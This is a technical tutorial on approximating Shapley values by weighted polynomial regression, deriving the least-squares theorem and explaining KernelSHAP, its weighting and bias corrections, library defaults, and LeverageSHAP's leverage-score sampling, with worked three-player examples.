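# Approximating Shapley values with polynomial regression: KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and PolySHAP

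## Shapley values as the solution of a regression

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve by acting together. Machine learning researchers now treat the inputs of a predictive model as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds, so that each input receives a share of the credit for a particular prediction. According to *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), Štrumbelj and Kononenko first suggested this use in 2010, and it spread widely after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built a general framework on it.

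The number of model runs needed to compute Shapley values exactly doubles with each additional input. KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and PolySHAP instead run the model on a sample of input subsets and fit a polynomial to the results. This works because Shapley values, though usually defined as averages, are also the coefficients of a certain weighted regression.

### Games and marginal contributions

The set of players is D = {1, …, d}, and a coalition S is any subset of D. A game ν is a function that gives each coalition a number ν(S), its worth when only its members are present. We assume that ν(∅) = 0. If a game doesn't satisfy this, subtracting ν(∅) from the value of every coalition fixes it without changing any Shapley value.

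Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the difference ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S). It usually depends on who is already in S: the owner of a left glove adds little to a group until somebody in it has a right one. Shapley's answer was to let the players arrive one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders of arrival. Grouping the orders by who has arrived before player i gives the formula

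φ_i = (1/d) Σ [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)] / C(d−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out player i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(d−1, |S|) coalitions of a given size without player i, so the division turns the contributions at each size into a mean. The factor 1/d then averages those means over the d possible sizes, from 0 to d−1. Every coalition size therefore has the same total weight, however many coalitions it contains.

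Shapley showed that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to ν(D) (efficiency). Interchangeable players get equal shares (symmetry). A player who never changes a coalition's value by joining it gets zero (null player). When two games are added, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games (additivity).

To apply the rule to a model, we must define the model's output when some features are "absent". The simplest convention replaces each absent feature with a fixed baseline value. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) uses this convention as its main example. Suppose a model predicts the rent of a flat from its floor area, age and distance from the centre, and the baseline is the average flat. The coalition {area} is then worth the predicted rent of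 a flat with the real floor area and the average age and distance, minus the predicted rent of the average flat. The full coalition is worth the predicted rent of the real flat minus that of the average flat, and the Shapley values divide this difference among the three features.

Other conventions include the marginal game, which averages the prediction over values of the absent features drawn from the data, and the conditional game, which averages only over values that are plausible given the features present. Jullum and colleagues argue for the conditional game because the marginal one runs the model on combinations absent from its training data, such as a studio flat with six bedrooms, where its output means little. The marginal game is much easier to compute and remains in common use. The choice of game changes the Shapley values themselves, so more sampling cannot correct a bad choice.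 The regression methods take ν as given and work the same way for any game.

For any of these games, the Shapley formula needs the value of every coalition. With d features, that means 2^d evaluations, or 4,096 for twelve features and more than a billion for thirty. In a marginal game, each evaluation is an average over many model runs. Linear models and decision trees have exact shortcuts, but for an arbitrary model, such as a deep neural network, approximation is the only practical option when d is large.

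### A game with three players

A small game makes the rest easier to follow. For any set of players T, let u_T be the function that equals 1 if the coalition S contains all of T, and 0 otherwise. Take three players and the game

ν = u_1 + 2u_2 + 4u_12 + 6u_123.

In a three-player game, player 1 adds 1 unit to any coalition and player 2 adds 2. Players 1 and 2 together add 4 more, and all three players together add another 6. Player 3 has no other effect. Writing ν(12) for ν({1,2}), the values are ν(1) = 1, ν(2) = 2, ν(3) = 0, ν(12) = 7, ν(13) = 1, ν(23) = 2 and ν(123) = 13. The model f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2 + 6x_1x_2x_3 gives the same values when the input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), so this is also an attribution game.

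Player 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition, an average of 3 to the single-player coalitions (5 to {2} and 1 to {3}), and 11 to {2,3}. The mean of 1, 3 and 11 is 5. For player 2, the mean contributions to coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 4 and 12, which average to 6. Player 3 adds 6 when both other players are present and nothing otherwise, and the mean of 0, 0 and 6 is 2. The Shapley values are therefore (5, 6, 2), which sum to 13 as they should.

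We can check this by splitting each term of the game equally among the players it involves. The equal split follows from symmetry and the zero share for players who change nothing. Player 1 gets 1 + 4/2 + 6/3 = 5, player 2 gets 2 + 4/2 + 6/3 = 6, and player 3 gets 6/3 = 2.

### The least-squares theorem

Now consider a different problem. Give each player i a number φ_i and approximate the worth of a coalition by the sum of its members' numbers. This is a linear model with one 0/1 variable per player. Among all choices with φ_1 + … + φ_d = ν(D), look for the one that minimises

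Σ μ(S) (ν(S) − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i)²,

where the outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty one and D, and the weight is

μ(S) = 1 / C(d−2, |S|−1).

The minimiser is exactly the vector of Shapley values. This theorem holds for every game, including games that no linear function fits well.

Faigle and Grabisch (2018), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, credit the result to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau, who in 1988 solved the problem for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size and identified the Shapley value as a special case. The abstract of *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games* traces a closely related version of the problem, and its solution, to M. Keane in 1968. Lundberg and Lee arrived at the same regression in 2017 through their work on explaining predictions, and noted that they had found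 the econometric precedent while preparing their paper.

The weights μ(S) are known as the Shapley kernel, and the literature prints them in more than one form. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, use the one above. Musco and Witter use w(s) = 1/(C(d, s)·s·(d−s)) for a coalition of size s. Writing out the factorials reconciles them:

C(d, s)·s·(d−s) = d! / ((s−1)!(d−s−1)!) = d(d−1)·C(d−2, s−1).

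So the first form is d(d−1) times the second. With four players, for instance, the first form gives weights 1, 1/2, 1 for sizes one, two and three, and the second gives 1/12, 1/24, 1/12. Lundberg and Lee put d−1 in the numerator of the second form, which gives a third scaling. All three have the same minimiser, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change it.

Faigle and Grabisch print C(d−2, s−1) in the formula where its reciprocal belongs. The error has no effect with three players, because every binomial involved equals 1. With four players, the worth of player i alone would get a factor of 1/8 in φ_i, where the Shapley formula requires 1/4.

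The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine has weight 1, while a coalition of five has weight 1/70. The second form divides by zero for the empty coalition and for D. Lundberg and Lee treat these weights as infinite, which forces the fit to be exact for both coalitions. Covert and Lee (2021) write the infinite weights as two constraints in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The intercept must equal ν(∅), which is zero here, and the φ_i must sum to ν(D), which is the efficiency constraint. The shapr software approximates these constraints with a large finite weight, such as a million.

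### Why the theorem holds

Lundberg and Lee's intuition is that the Shapley value of player i is a difference between two means, one over coalitions with the player and one over coalitions without, and least squares computes means, so it is plausible that some weighting would work. A short proof, following Musco and Witter, shows why this particular weighting works.

Use the weights w(s) and expand the square. The part that is quadratic in φ is φᵀMφ, where M is the normal matrix of the regression. Its entry M_ij is the total weight of the coalitions (other than D) that contain both i and j. Off the diagonal, this total is the same number c for every pair, because the weights depend only on size. The diagonal entry M_ii also counts the coalitions that contain i but not j. There are C(d−2, s−1) of these at size s, each with weight 1/(d(d−1)·C(d−2, s−1)), so each size contributes 1/(d(d−1)).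 There are d−1 sizes, and together they contribute 1/d. Hence

M = (1/d)·I + c·11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of ones.

The constraint fixes the sum of the φ_i, so the φ_i can change only by amounts that sum to zero. Let P = I − 11ᵀ/d be the projection that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. Since P1 = 0, the term in c drops out, and the constrained normal matrix is PMP = P/d. The objective therefore has the same curvature in every direction the constraint allows, and solving the regression requires no matrix inversion.

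The part of the objective that is linear in φ is −2 Σ_i φ_i b_i, where b_i is the sum of w(|S|)ν(S) over the coalitions that contain i, again leaving out D. Up to a constant, then, the problem is to minimise |φ|²/d − 2φ·b subject to the constraint. The solution is the point on the plane Σφ_i = ν(D) nearest to d·b:

φ_i = ν(D)/d + d·b_i − Σ_j b_j.

The last step is to find the coefficient of each ν(S) in this expression. If S contains i, the coefficient is w(s)(d−s) = 1/(d·C(d−1, s−1)). If S does not contain i, it is −w(s)s = −1/(d·C(d−1, s)). These match the coefficients in the Shapley formula. The full coalition has coefficient 1/d there, which the first term supplies. The two expressions are therefore the same, and the equal curvature guarantees that no other minimiser exists.

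The last step also shows that the worth of a single coalition enters the Shapley value of every player, with a plus sign for members and a minus sign for everyone else. Each evaluation in a regression therefore helps to estimate all d Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that when a method samples marginal contributions directly, each evaluation helps to estimate at most two.

### The example again, by regression

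With three players, all six coalitions between the empty one and D have weight 1. The task is to choose φ_1, φ_2 and φ_3 with sum 13 so as to minimise

(1−φ_1)² + (2−φ_2)² + (0−φ_3)² + (7−φ_1−φ_2)² + (1−φ_1−φ_3)² + (2−φ_2−φ_3)².

The constraint simplifies the last three terms. Since φ_1 + φ_2 = 13 − φ_3, the fourth term is (φ_3−6)². Likewise, the fifth is (φ_2−12)² and the sixth is (φ_1−11)². Now φ_1 appears only in (φ_1−1)² + (φ_1−11)², which is smallest at the midpoint, 6. The midpoints for φ_2 and φ_3 are 7 and 3. The three midpoints add up to 16, which is 3 more than the constraint allows. All three parabolas have the same curvature, so subtracting 1 from each midpoint meets the constraint with the smallest increase in the sum, which gives (5, 6, 2) again.

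| Coalition | ν(S) | Linear fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| {2} | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| {3} | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| {1,2} | 7 | 11 | −4 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| {1,2,3} | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even though the regression fits poorly. It overestimates the value of every coalition except the last, and the squared residuals add up to 124.

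The regression coefficients equal the Shapley values only for this combination of weights and constraint. *Individual weighted excess and least square values* (Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues) gives an example in which three creditors claim 30, 40 and 60 from a bankrupt estate of 80, and a coalition is worth whatever remains after all other creditors have been paid in full. Equal weights on single creditors and pairs give the Shapley values, about (18.3, 23.3, 38.3). Setting the weight on single creditors to zero gives (13.3, 23.3, 43.3), which moves 5 units from the smallest claimant to the largest. Changing the constraint also changes the result. If all eight coalitions of the running game have equal weight, the intercept is free and there is no efficiency constraint, least squares returns the Banzhaf values instead. These are (4.5, 5.5, 1.5), which leaves 1.5 of the 13 units unallocated.

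### Four choices

The full regression needs the same 2^d evaluations as the formula, so the theorem alone does not reduce the computation. Running the regression on only m coalitions requires fewer evaluations, but it involves four decisions.

One choice is which coalitions to evaluate, and the estimate depends on this choice when the game is not linear. In the running game, a regression on the three single players alone gives roughly (4.3, 5.3, 3.3), and a regression on the three pairs alone gives roughly (5.7, 6.7, 0.7). The exact Shapley values are (5, 6, 2), so the two estimates are off in opposite directions. If the game were linear, there would be no residuals and either sample would give the exact values.

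The weights in the sampled regression depend on both the Shapley kernel μ and the sampling rule. If the rule picks coalition S with probability p(S), each sampled squared error needs the weight μ(S)/p(S) for the sampled objective to match the full one on average, up to a constant factor. KernelSHAP samples in proportion to μ, so this ratio is constant and every draw has the same weight. LeverageSHAP samples by a different rule, so its draws need unequal weights.

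The basis is the set of functions used to build the fitted polynomial. A linear fit uses one indicator per player. PolySHAP adds the functions u_T for larger sets T. Other bases describe the same polynomials with different coefficients.

Finally, the order k is the size of the largest set of players that gets its own term. The theorem concerns order 1. An order-3 polynomial fits the running game exactly, with seven columns in the regression instead of three. The number of columns grows quickly with the number of players. For d = 20, order 2 needs 210 columns and order 3 needs 1,350. PolySHAP requires more evaluations than columns, so a budget of 500 coalitions is enough for the full second-order polynomial but far too small for the third-order one.

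## KernelSHAP: fitting a linear model to sampled coalitions

KernelSHAP uses the simplest option for each of the four choices. It fits a polynomial of order 1 with one indicator per player and samples coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee derived it from LIME, an earlier explanation method that also fits a linear model to a predictor's outputs on altered inputs. LIME weights those outputs by a rule of thumb, and its coefficients are generally not Shapley values. KernelSHAP keeps the regression but weights the outputs by μ instead.

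### The algorithm

1. Evaluate ν(∅) and ν(D). These two values fix the constraint, and the sampling leaves both coalitions out.
2. Draw a size s between 1 and d−1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(d−s)), then pick s of the d players uniformly at random. Do this L times, allowing repeats.
3. Evaluate ν on each distinct coalition drawn. The number of distinct coalitions is the budget m, which repeats make smaller than L.
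4. Give each draw the weight μ(S)/p(S), where p(S) is the probability of drawing S.
5. Find the φ_1, …, φ_d that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, subject to φ_1 + … + φ_d = ν(D).
6. Return these coefficients as the estimated Shapley values.

Step 2 draws each coalition in two stages to avoid listing all 2^d coalitions. The C(d, s) coalitions of size s each have kernel weight 1/C(d−2, s−1), so their total weight is d(d−1)/(s(d−s)). Drawing a size with probability proportional to this total, and then a coalition of that size uniformly, gives every coalition a probability proportional to μ(S). With ten players, 39% of draws have size one or nine and 7% have size five.

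The weights in step 4 cancel for the same reason. Let e(S) be the error of the linear fit on coalition S, and let Q be the sum of μ(S) over all coalitions except ∅ and D. Since p(S) = μ(S)/Q, the full objective is

Σ μ(S) e(S)² = Q · Σ p(S) e(S)².

The sum on the right is the expected squared error of a randomly drawn coalition, and a plain average over the draws estimates it. The ratio μ(S)/p(S) equals Q for every coalition, so it doesn't change the minimizer. KernelSHAP therefore solves an unweighted regression in which a coalition drawn three times counts three times. Multiplying by μ(S) as well would apply the kernel twice and leave mid-sized coalitions with almost no influence.

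### Imposing the efficiency constraint

Software handles the constraint in step 5 in three ways. The first, which shapr uses, is to add ∅ and D to the regression as ordinary rows with very large weights. A demonstration notebook from SHAP, the Python library that implements Lundberg and Lee's methods, does the same with a weight of 10,000. This method needs no special code, but it enforces the constraint only approximately. Larger weights enforce it more closely but make the linear system harder to solve accurately.

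Lundberg and Lee suggest eliminating variables instead. The intercept is known, and the last coefficient must equal ν(D) minus the sum of all the others, including the intercept. Substituting this into the regression leaves d−1 free coefficients. For a coalition S that contains player d, the target becomes ν(S) − ν(D), and the variable for each player outside S takes the value −1. The constraint then holds exactly, and the solution is the same whichever player is eliminated.

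Projection treats all players alike. It first gives each player an equal share, ν(D)/d, and then estimates only the deviations from that share, which must sum to zero. Under an equal split, a coalition of size s would be worth (s/d)·ν(D), so the method subtracts this amount from the target. It also subtracts s/d from each entry of the coalition's 0/1 row, which removes the direction that the constraint has already fixed. An unconstrained least-squares fit then gives the deviations, and adding ν(D)/d to each gives the Shapley estimates. The documentation for shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, describes this procedure for its leverage-score estimator.

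Elimination and projection give the same answer, and large weights give nearly the same one. In the four-coalition example below, a weight of 10,000 on ∅ and D leaves the fitted value of D about 0.0004 short of 13.

### Four coalitions of the running game

Suppose the draws in the running game are {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2}, with values 1, 2, 0 and 7. The task is to minimise

(1−φ_1)² + (2−φ_2)² + (0−φ_3)² + (7−φ_1−φ_2)²

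with φ_1 + φ_2 + φ_3 = 13. Covert and Lee give a closed form for this kind of problem. Write each coalition as a column z of zeros and ones. Let  be the average of zzᵀ over the draws and b̂ the average of z·ν(S). The solution is

φ̂ = Â⁻¹b̂ + Â⁻¹1 · (ν(D) − 1ᵀÂ⁻¹b̂) / (1ᵀÂ⁻¹1).

The first term is the solution to the regression without the constraint. Here it is (2.33, 3.33, 0), which sums to 5.67 and leaves 7.33 units unassigned. The second term distributes those units in proportion to the entries of Â⁻¹1, which are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3 for this sample. Players 1 and 2 each receive 1.47 more and player 3 receives 4.4, so the estimate is (3.8, 4.8, 4.4). The exact Shapley values are (5, 6, 2).

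Player 3 receives so much credit because only one sampled coalition contains it, while two contain each of the other players. Raising its coefficient therefore adds the least error to the fit, so the constraint assigns most of the missing credit to player 3. In the full regression, all players appear equally often, so the constraint divides any shortfall equally among them.

### Bias, variance and the unbiased version

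KernelSHAP's estimate, Â⁻¹b̂, depends on which coalitions are drawn. Â and b̂ are each unbiased, but the estimate need not be, because inverting an unbiased estimate generally introduces bias. The same draws also determine both terms, so their errors are correlated. Covert and Lee could not derive the resulting bias algebraically, but they showed that the estimate converges to the Shapley values as the number of draws grows, provided that the game is bounded.

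A standard expansion of the inverse suggests that the bias should be small, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Its square would then shrink as 1/L², while the variance shrinks only as 1/L. The running game is too symmetric to produce any bias. The estimates from all fifteen ways of choosing four of its six intermediate coalitions average exactly (5, 6, 2). Bias can appear only with four or more players.

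Covert and Lee also built a provably unbiased version. Let A and b be the values that  and b̂ approach as the number of draws grows. The matrix A depends only on the sampling rule, not on the game, so it can be computed in advance. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities that a draw contains a given player, which equal 1/2 for any d. Its off-diagonal entries are the probabilities that a draw contains a given pair, for example 1/6 with three players. The unbiased version puts the exact A in the closed form and estimates only b. The result is linear in the estimate of b, so on average it equals the true Shapley values.

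To compare the two, Covert and Lee took one prediction from a census income model, ran each estimator 250 times at a range of sample sizes, and split the squared error into bias and variance. Variance made up nearly all of the error for both. KernelSHAP had almost no bias and far less variance than the unbiased version. They then repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 256 draws per run and 100 runs per prediction:

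| Dataset | Variance, KernelSHAP | Variance, unbiased version | Draws the unbiased version needs for equal accuracy, as a multiple of KernelSHAP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 30 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0006 | 0.0125 | 24 |
| German credit | 0.0002 | 0.2561 | 1,270 |

The last column comes from a separate set of runs with 2,048 draws each. On a fourth dataset, of breast cancer subtypes, the multiple was 36. The squared bias of KernelSHAP rounded to zero at four decimal places on all three datasets in the table. The unbiased version still had a measured squared bias of up to 0.0026. Covert and Lee attribute this to estimation error, which is consistent with the variance, since the average of 100 unbiased runs with variance 0.2561 has a mean squared error of 0.0026.

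A linear game shows why using the exact A can make the estimates worse. Suppose the three players always add 5, 6 and 2 to a coalition's value, and we use the same four coalitions as before. KernelSHAP returns (5, 6, 2) exactly, because the linear fit has no error on any coalition. The unbiased version returns (7.6, 8.3, −2.9). Players 1 and 2 each appear in two of the four draws and player 3 in only one, which inflates the first two entries of the estimated b relative to the third. KernelSHAP's Â has the same imbalance, so the two cancel. The exact A weights all players equally, so the imbalance in b remains and distorts the estimates.

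In general, the noise in KernelSHAP comes from the errors of the linear fit, and the noise in the unbiased version comes from the values ν(S). KernelSHAP is more accurate when a linear function explains most of the variation between coalitions, which appears to have been the case on all four datasets. It is less accurate in the running game, where the squared errors of the linear fit add up to 124 and the squared values of the same six coalitions add up to only 59. Over the fifteen possible samples of four coalitions, KernelSHAP has a mean squared error of 19.0, compared with 5.0 for the unbiased version.

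Part of the gap in the table may also arise because Covert and Lee's unbiased version averages the raw model output rather than its change from ν(∅). If a model outputs something near 0.7 for every coalition, that constant adds noise to the estimate of b, although it doesn't affect the Shapley values. KernelSHAP avoids this problem by subtracting ν(∅) first.

In experiments, Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP's variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of draws, which they could prove only for the unbiased version. This let them estimate KernelSHAP's uncertainty by splitting the draws into batches, computing an estimate from each, and scaling down the spread of these estimates to match the full sample size. They stop sampling once the largest standard deviation falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley estimates.

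### Enumerating the smallest and largest coalitions

Drawing coalitions with replacement is wasteful for the sizes that matter most, 1 and d−1. There are few coalitions of these sizes, and each has a high probability, so some are drawn repeatedly while others may never be drawn. The SHAP library avoids this by evaluating every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes and sampling only from the sizes between them.

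*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2025) describes the rule. The library starts with sizes 1 and d−1 and includes all coalitions of these sizes if a random sample of the available budget would be expected to contain them. It then subtracts them from the budget and repeats the test for sizes 2 and d−2, and so on. With ten players and a budget of 100, each single player has a probability of 0.0196 of being drawn, so about 51 draws would be expected to include it once. The budget is larger than that, so the library evaluates all 20 coalitions of sizes one and nine, which leaves 80 evaluations. Including all coalitions of sizes two and eight would need a remaining budget of 248, or 268 in total, so the library samples from sizes two to eight instead.

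The fully evaluated coalitions keep their exact kernel weights, about 39% of the total in this example. The sampled coalitions split the other 61% in proportion to how often each was drawn, and only their part of the objective is random. In Olsen and Jullum's experiments, the error dropped sharply at budgets where another size became fully enumerated, such as 268 with ten players, so a budget just above one of these thresholds is a good choice. They also tried including every coalition of a given size as soon as the budget could hold them all, but the results were erratic at budgets that still required some sampling.

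Enumeration also makes the sampling faster. With 20 players, random draws in complementary pairs took about 81 million attempts on average to find all 1,048,576 coalitions. Enumerating the extreme sizes reduced this to about 2.3 million. But repeated draws don't require new model runs, and model runs usually take most of the time.

### Correcting the weights

Counting repeated draws adds more noise. Suppose seven draws in the running game hit all six intermediate coalitions, with {1} drawn twice. We then know every value of the game and can compute the Shapley values exactly, but KernelSHAP gives {1} double weight and returns (4, 6.5, 2.5) instead. From here on, we call an estimator *consistent* if it gives the exact Shapley values once all coalitions have been evaluated. KernelSHAP with frequency weights is not consistent, because it only approaches the Shapley values as the number of draws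 goes to infinity.

Replacing each frequency with μ(S) looks like the obvious repair, but Olsen and Jullum found that it performs poorly unless the budget covers almost every coalition. The sampling has already favoured coalitions with a large μ(S), so weighting by μ(S) favours them again. They instead replace the count with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at least once. A coalition with probability p comes up Lp times on average in L draws, and it comes up at least once with probability 1 − (1−p)^L. The corrected weight is therefore

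Lp / (1 − (1−p)^L).

This is close to 1 for a rare coalition, which has probably appeared only once if it appears at all. For a common coalition, it is close to Lp, which is proportional to the kernel. With ten players and 100 draws, a single player gets a weight of about 2.3 and a coalition of five gets about 1.0, whereas the uncorrected kernel would make the single player count 70 times as much as the coalition of five. The corrected weights are equal for all coalitions of the same size. In the seven-draw example, they give (5, 6, 2).

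Olsen and Jullum tested the correction on three models: gradient-boosted trees with ten features, a linear model with 20, and a random forest that predicts red wine quality from eleven chemical measurements. They computed the Shapley values from all coalitions and measured each scheme's mean absolute error against these over 150 to 500 repetitions. Their best scheme enumerated the extreme sizes, paired every sampled coalition with its complement, and used corrected weights. For the same accuracy, it needed 50% to 95% fewer coalitions than plain KernelSHAP, 25% to 50% fewer than KernelSHAP with complements, and 5% to 50% fewer than the SHAP library's scheme.

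Several changes contributed to these savings, but the correction does seem to account for much of the gain over sampling with complements, because corrected weights without any enumeration came a close second in most settings. Even with these savings, reaching an error of 0.003 on the wine data took about 800 of the 2,048 coalitions, and the Shapley values there averaged about 0.04 in size. The derivation doesn't depend on using conditional games, but all three tests used them, so Olsen and Jullum did not measure the savings for marginal games, which most software uses. They also offer no theoretical guarantee for the corrected weights.

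### What the libraries do by default

Libraries that implement KernelSHAP choose defaults for these options, and some of those defaults affect the result more than the sampling does. According to the SHAP documentation, the default budget is 2d + 2,048 model evaluations per prediction, each averaged over a background dataset. This covers every coalition for up to eleven features and about half of them for twelve. For 30 features, it covers 2,108 of more than a billion coalitions.

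The library also selects features before the final fit, using a lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients that sets many of them to zero. It then fits the remaining features without the penalty. Since version 0.47.0, it keeps ten features by default. Earlier versions selected features only when the sample covered less than 20% of all coalitions, and chose how many to keep by the Akaike information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of coefficients. At the default budget, selection used to start at 14 features and now starts at 11. The same call can therefore return different values before and after version 0.47.0.

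Features that the lasso drops get a value of exactly zero, whatever their true Shapley value. The estimates must still sum to ν(D), so the other features get the missing credit. If we keep only players 1 and 2 in the running game and fit all six coalitions, the result is (6, 7, 0), with player 3's two units split equally between the other players. With full enumeration, the split is equal in any game, whichever features interact, because the curvature is the same in every direction. In a model with 20 interchangeable features, ten would get about twice their proper share and ten would get nothing, which violates the symmetry property. More sampling doesn't help. With eleven features, the default budget evaluates every coalition, and the default selection can still set one feature to zero.

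Selection can be worthwhile when most features are irrelevant. Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP with this kind of lasso on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size and found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than direct sampling of marginal contributions, particularly with the lasso penalty. When only 3 of 100 features matter, a limit of ten does little harm and removes a lot of noise. For a model with many small effects, setting the limit to the number of features is safer because it keeps them all.

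The shapiq version of KernelSHAP lists no L1 option, so every player keeps a coefficient. By default it doesn't add complements, and the user must choose the budget. If the budget covers all coalitions, the result is exact. In shapiq's *KernelSHAP* example, the game has eight players and is linear except for one interaction, worth 0.5, between two of them. With a budget of 200 out of 256 coalitions, the estimates for those two are 0.646 and 0.557, against exact values of 0.65 and 0.55. The largest error, 0.018, is for a player who takes no part in the interaction and whose exact value is 0.2. When a linear model is fitted to a sample, an interaction it cannot represent can distort any player's coefficient.

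Other packages differ mainly in how many coalitions they evaluate. According to RDocumentation, the R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features. For more features, it combines exact calculation for some coalitions with sampled pairs of coalitions. Captum's *KernelShap*, written for neural networks in PyTorch, takes 25 samples by default. For a model with 30 features, that is fewer samples than coefficients, so infinitely many sets of attributions fit the sample equally well.

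## LeverageSHAP: sampling coalitions by leverage score

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weight in the regression, but a coalition's influence on the fit also depends on how many players it contains. LeverageSHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced, samples coalitions by leverage score, a measure of influence that accounts for both. It uses the same basis, order, kernel weights and efficiency constraint as KernelSHAP and changes only the sampling.

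### What a leverage score measures

Suppose we fit a straight line to the rents of ten flats, using only floor area. Nine flats have between 50 and 60 square metres, and the tenth has 200. The slope depends almost entirely on the tenth flat's rent. If we could look up only a few of the rents, we would want to include that one, and we could work this out from the floor areas alone.

Leverage scores make this idea precise. Write a least-squares problem as minimising |Ax − b|², where A has one row a_Sᵀ for each coalition S and b holds the targets. The leverage score of S is

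ℓ(S) = a_Sᵀ(AᵀA)⁺a_S,

where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions that it doesn't send to zero. The score also equals the maximum of (a_Sᵀx)²/|Ax|² over all x, which is the largest share of |Ax|² that this row can contribute. It lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that some change in the coefficients affects only this row, so a sample without the row cannot determine them all. The scores of all the rows add up to the rank of A, which is the number of free coefficients.

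The leverage scores depend only on A, not on b. In attribution, we can write down the rows of A without running the model, while each entry of b requires at least one model run. We can therefore compute the scores first and use them to choose which entries of b to compute. Researchers call this kind of problem active learning. Musco and Witter use its "agnostic" form, which doesn't assume that a linear function fits the targets.

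Sampling by leverage also makes it unlikely that any coefficient goes unmeasured. With high probability, O(d log d) suitably reweighted draws preserve |Ax|² to within a constant factor for every x at once. The logarithm comes from cases where each of d rows holds the only information about one coefficient. The sample then needs all d rows, and collecting d equally likely items at random takes about d log d draws.

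### The closed form

Computing leverage scores usually takes about as much work as solving the regression, and this regression has almost 2^d rows. Musco and Witter avoid the computation by deriving a formula for the scores.

The first step is to remove the efficiency constraint by projection, which leaves the deviations from an equal split, x, as the unknowns. Let z_S be the 0/1 vector of coalition S, s its size, and P the projection that subtracts a vector's mean from its entries. Including the square root of the kernel weight, the row for S is

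a_S = √w(s) · Pz_S, with w(s) = 1/(C(d, s)·s·(d−s)).

The normal matrix AᵀA is the matrix PMP from the proof of the least-squares theorem, which equals P/d. P leaves vectors that sum to zero unchanged, so the pseudoinverse of P/d is dP. The leverage score is therefore d times the squared length of a_S.

The vector Pz_S has s entries equal to 1 − s/d and d−s entries equal to −s/d. Its squared length is

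s(1 − s/d)² + (d−s)(s/d)² = s(d−s)/d.

Multiplying by d and by w(s) gives

ℓ(S) = w(s)·s(d−s) = 1/C(d, s).

The kernel weight has s(d−s) in its denominator, and the squared length of the projected row has the same factor in its numerator. A mid-sized coalition splits the players more evenly into members and non-members, so its row is long even though its weight is small. KernelSHAP's sampling rule depends only on the weight.

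There are C(d, s) coalitions of size s, so the scores at each size add up to 1. Over all d−1 sizes they add up to d−1, the number of free coefficients. Sampling by leverage therefore means choosing a size uniformly at random, then choosing uniformly among the coalitions of that size. With ten players, KernelSHAP draws size one with probability 0.196 and size five with probability 0.071, while leverage sampling draws each size with probability 0.111.

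In the running game, all six intermediate coalitions have a leverage score of 1/3 and equal kernel weights, so KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP have the same sampling probabilities for three players. The probabilities differ from four players onwards. With four players, KernelSHAP draws sizes one, two and three with probabilities 0.364, 0.273 and 0.364, while LeverageSHAP draws each size with probability 1/3.

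The ratio μ(S)/p(S), which sets the regression weights, is now proportional to 1/(s(d−s)). With ten players, each draw of a one-player coalition counts 25/9 (about 2.8) times as much as a draw of a five-player coalition.

### The algorithm

LeverageSHAP samples without replacement, by deciding separately for each coalition whether to include it:

1. Evaluate ν(∅) and ν(D), which leaves m−2 evaluations.
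2. Find the oversampling constant c for which the sum of min(C(d, s), c) over the sizes from 1 to d−1 equals m−2. The sum increases with c, so a binary search finds the constant quickly.
3. Include each coalition with probability q(S) = min(1, c/C(d, s)), together with its complement, which has the same probability. One random decision settles both.
4. Evaluate ν on the coalitions included, and give each one the weight μ(S)/q(S).
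5. Solve the weighted regression for the deviations x and add ν(D)/d to each.

Taken literally, the third step would need a coin flip for every pair of coalitions. The algorithm gets the same result by drawing the number of successful flips at each size s from a binomial distribution and then choosing that many distinct coalitions of that size. When d is large, the binomial coefficients overflow ordinary number formats. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) replace the binomial draw with a Poisson draw once C(d, s) reaches 10 billion. This let them run the method on images with 3,072 features.

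With ten players and a budget of 100, the constant c is about 11.1. Sizes one and nine have ten coalitions each, which is less than c, so the sample contains all 20 of them. It contains 11.1 coalitions on average from each of the other seven sizes. Each two-player coalition is included with probability 0.25, and each five-player coalition with probability 0.04. If a single-player coalition has weight 1, a sampled two-player coalition has weight 0.50 and a sampled five-player coalition has weight 0.32.

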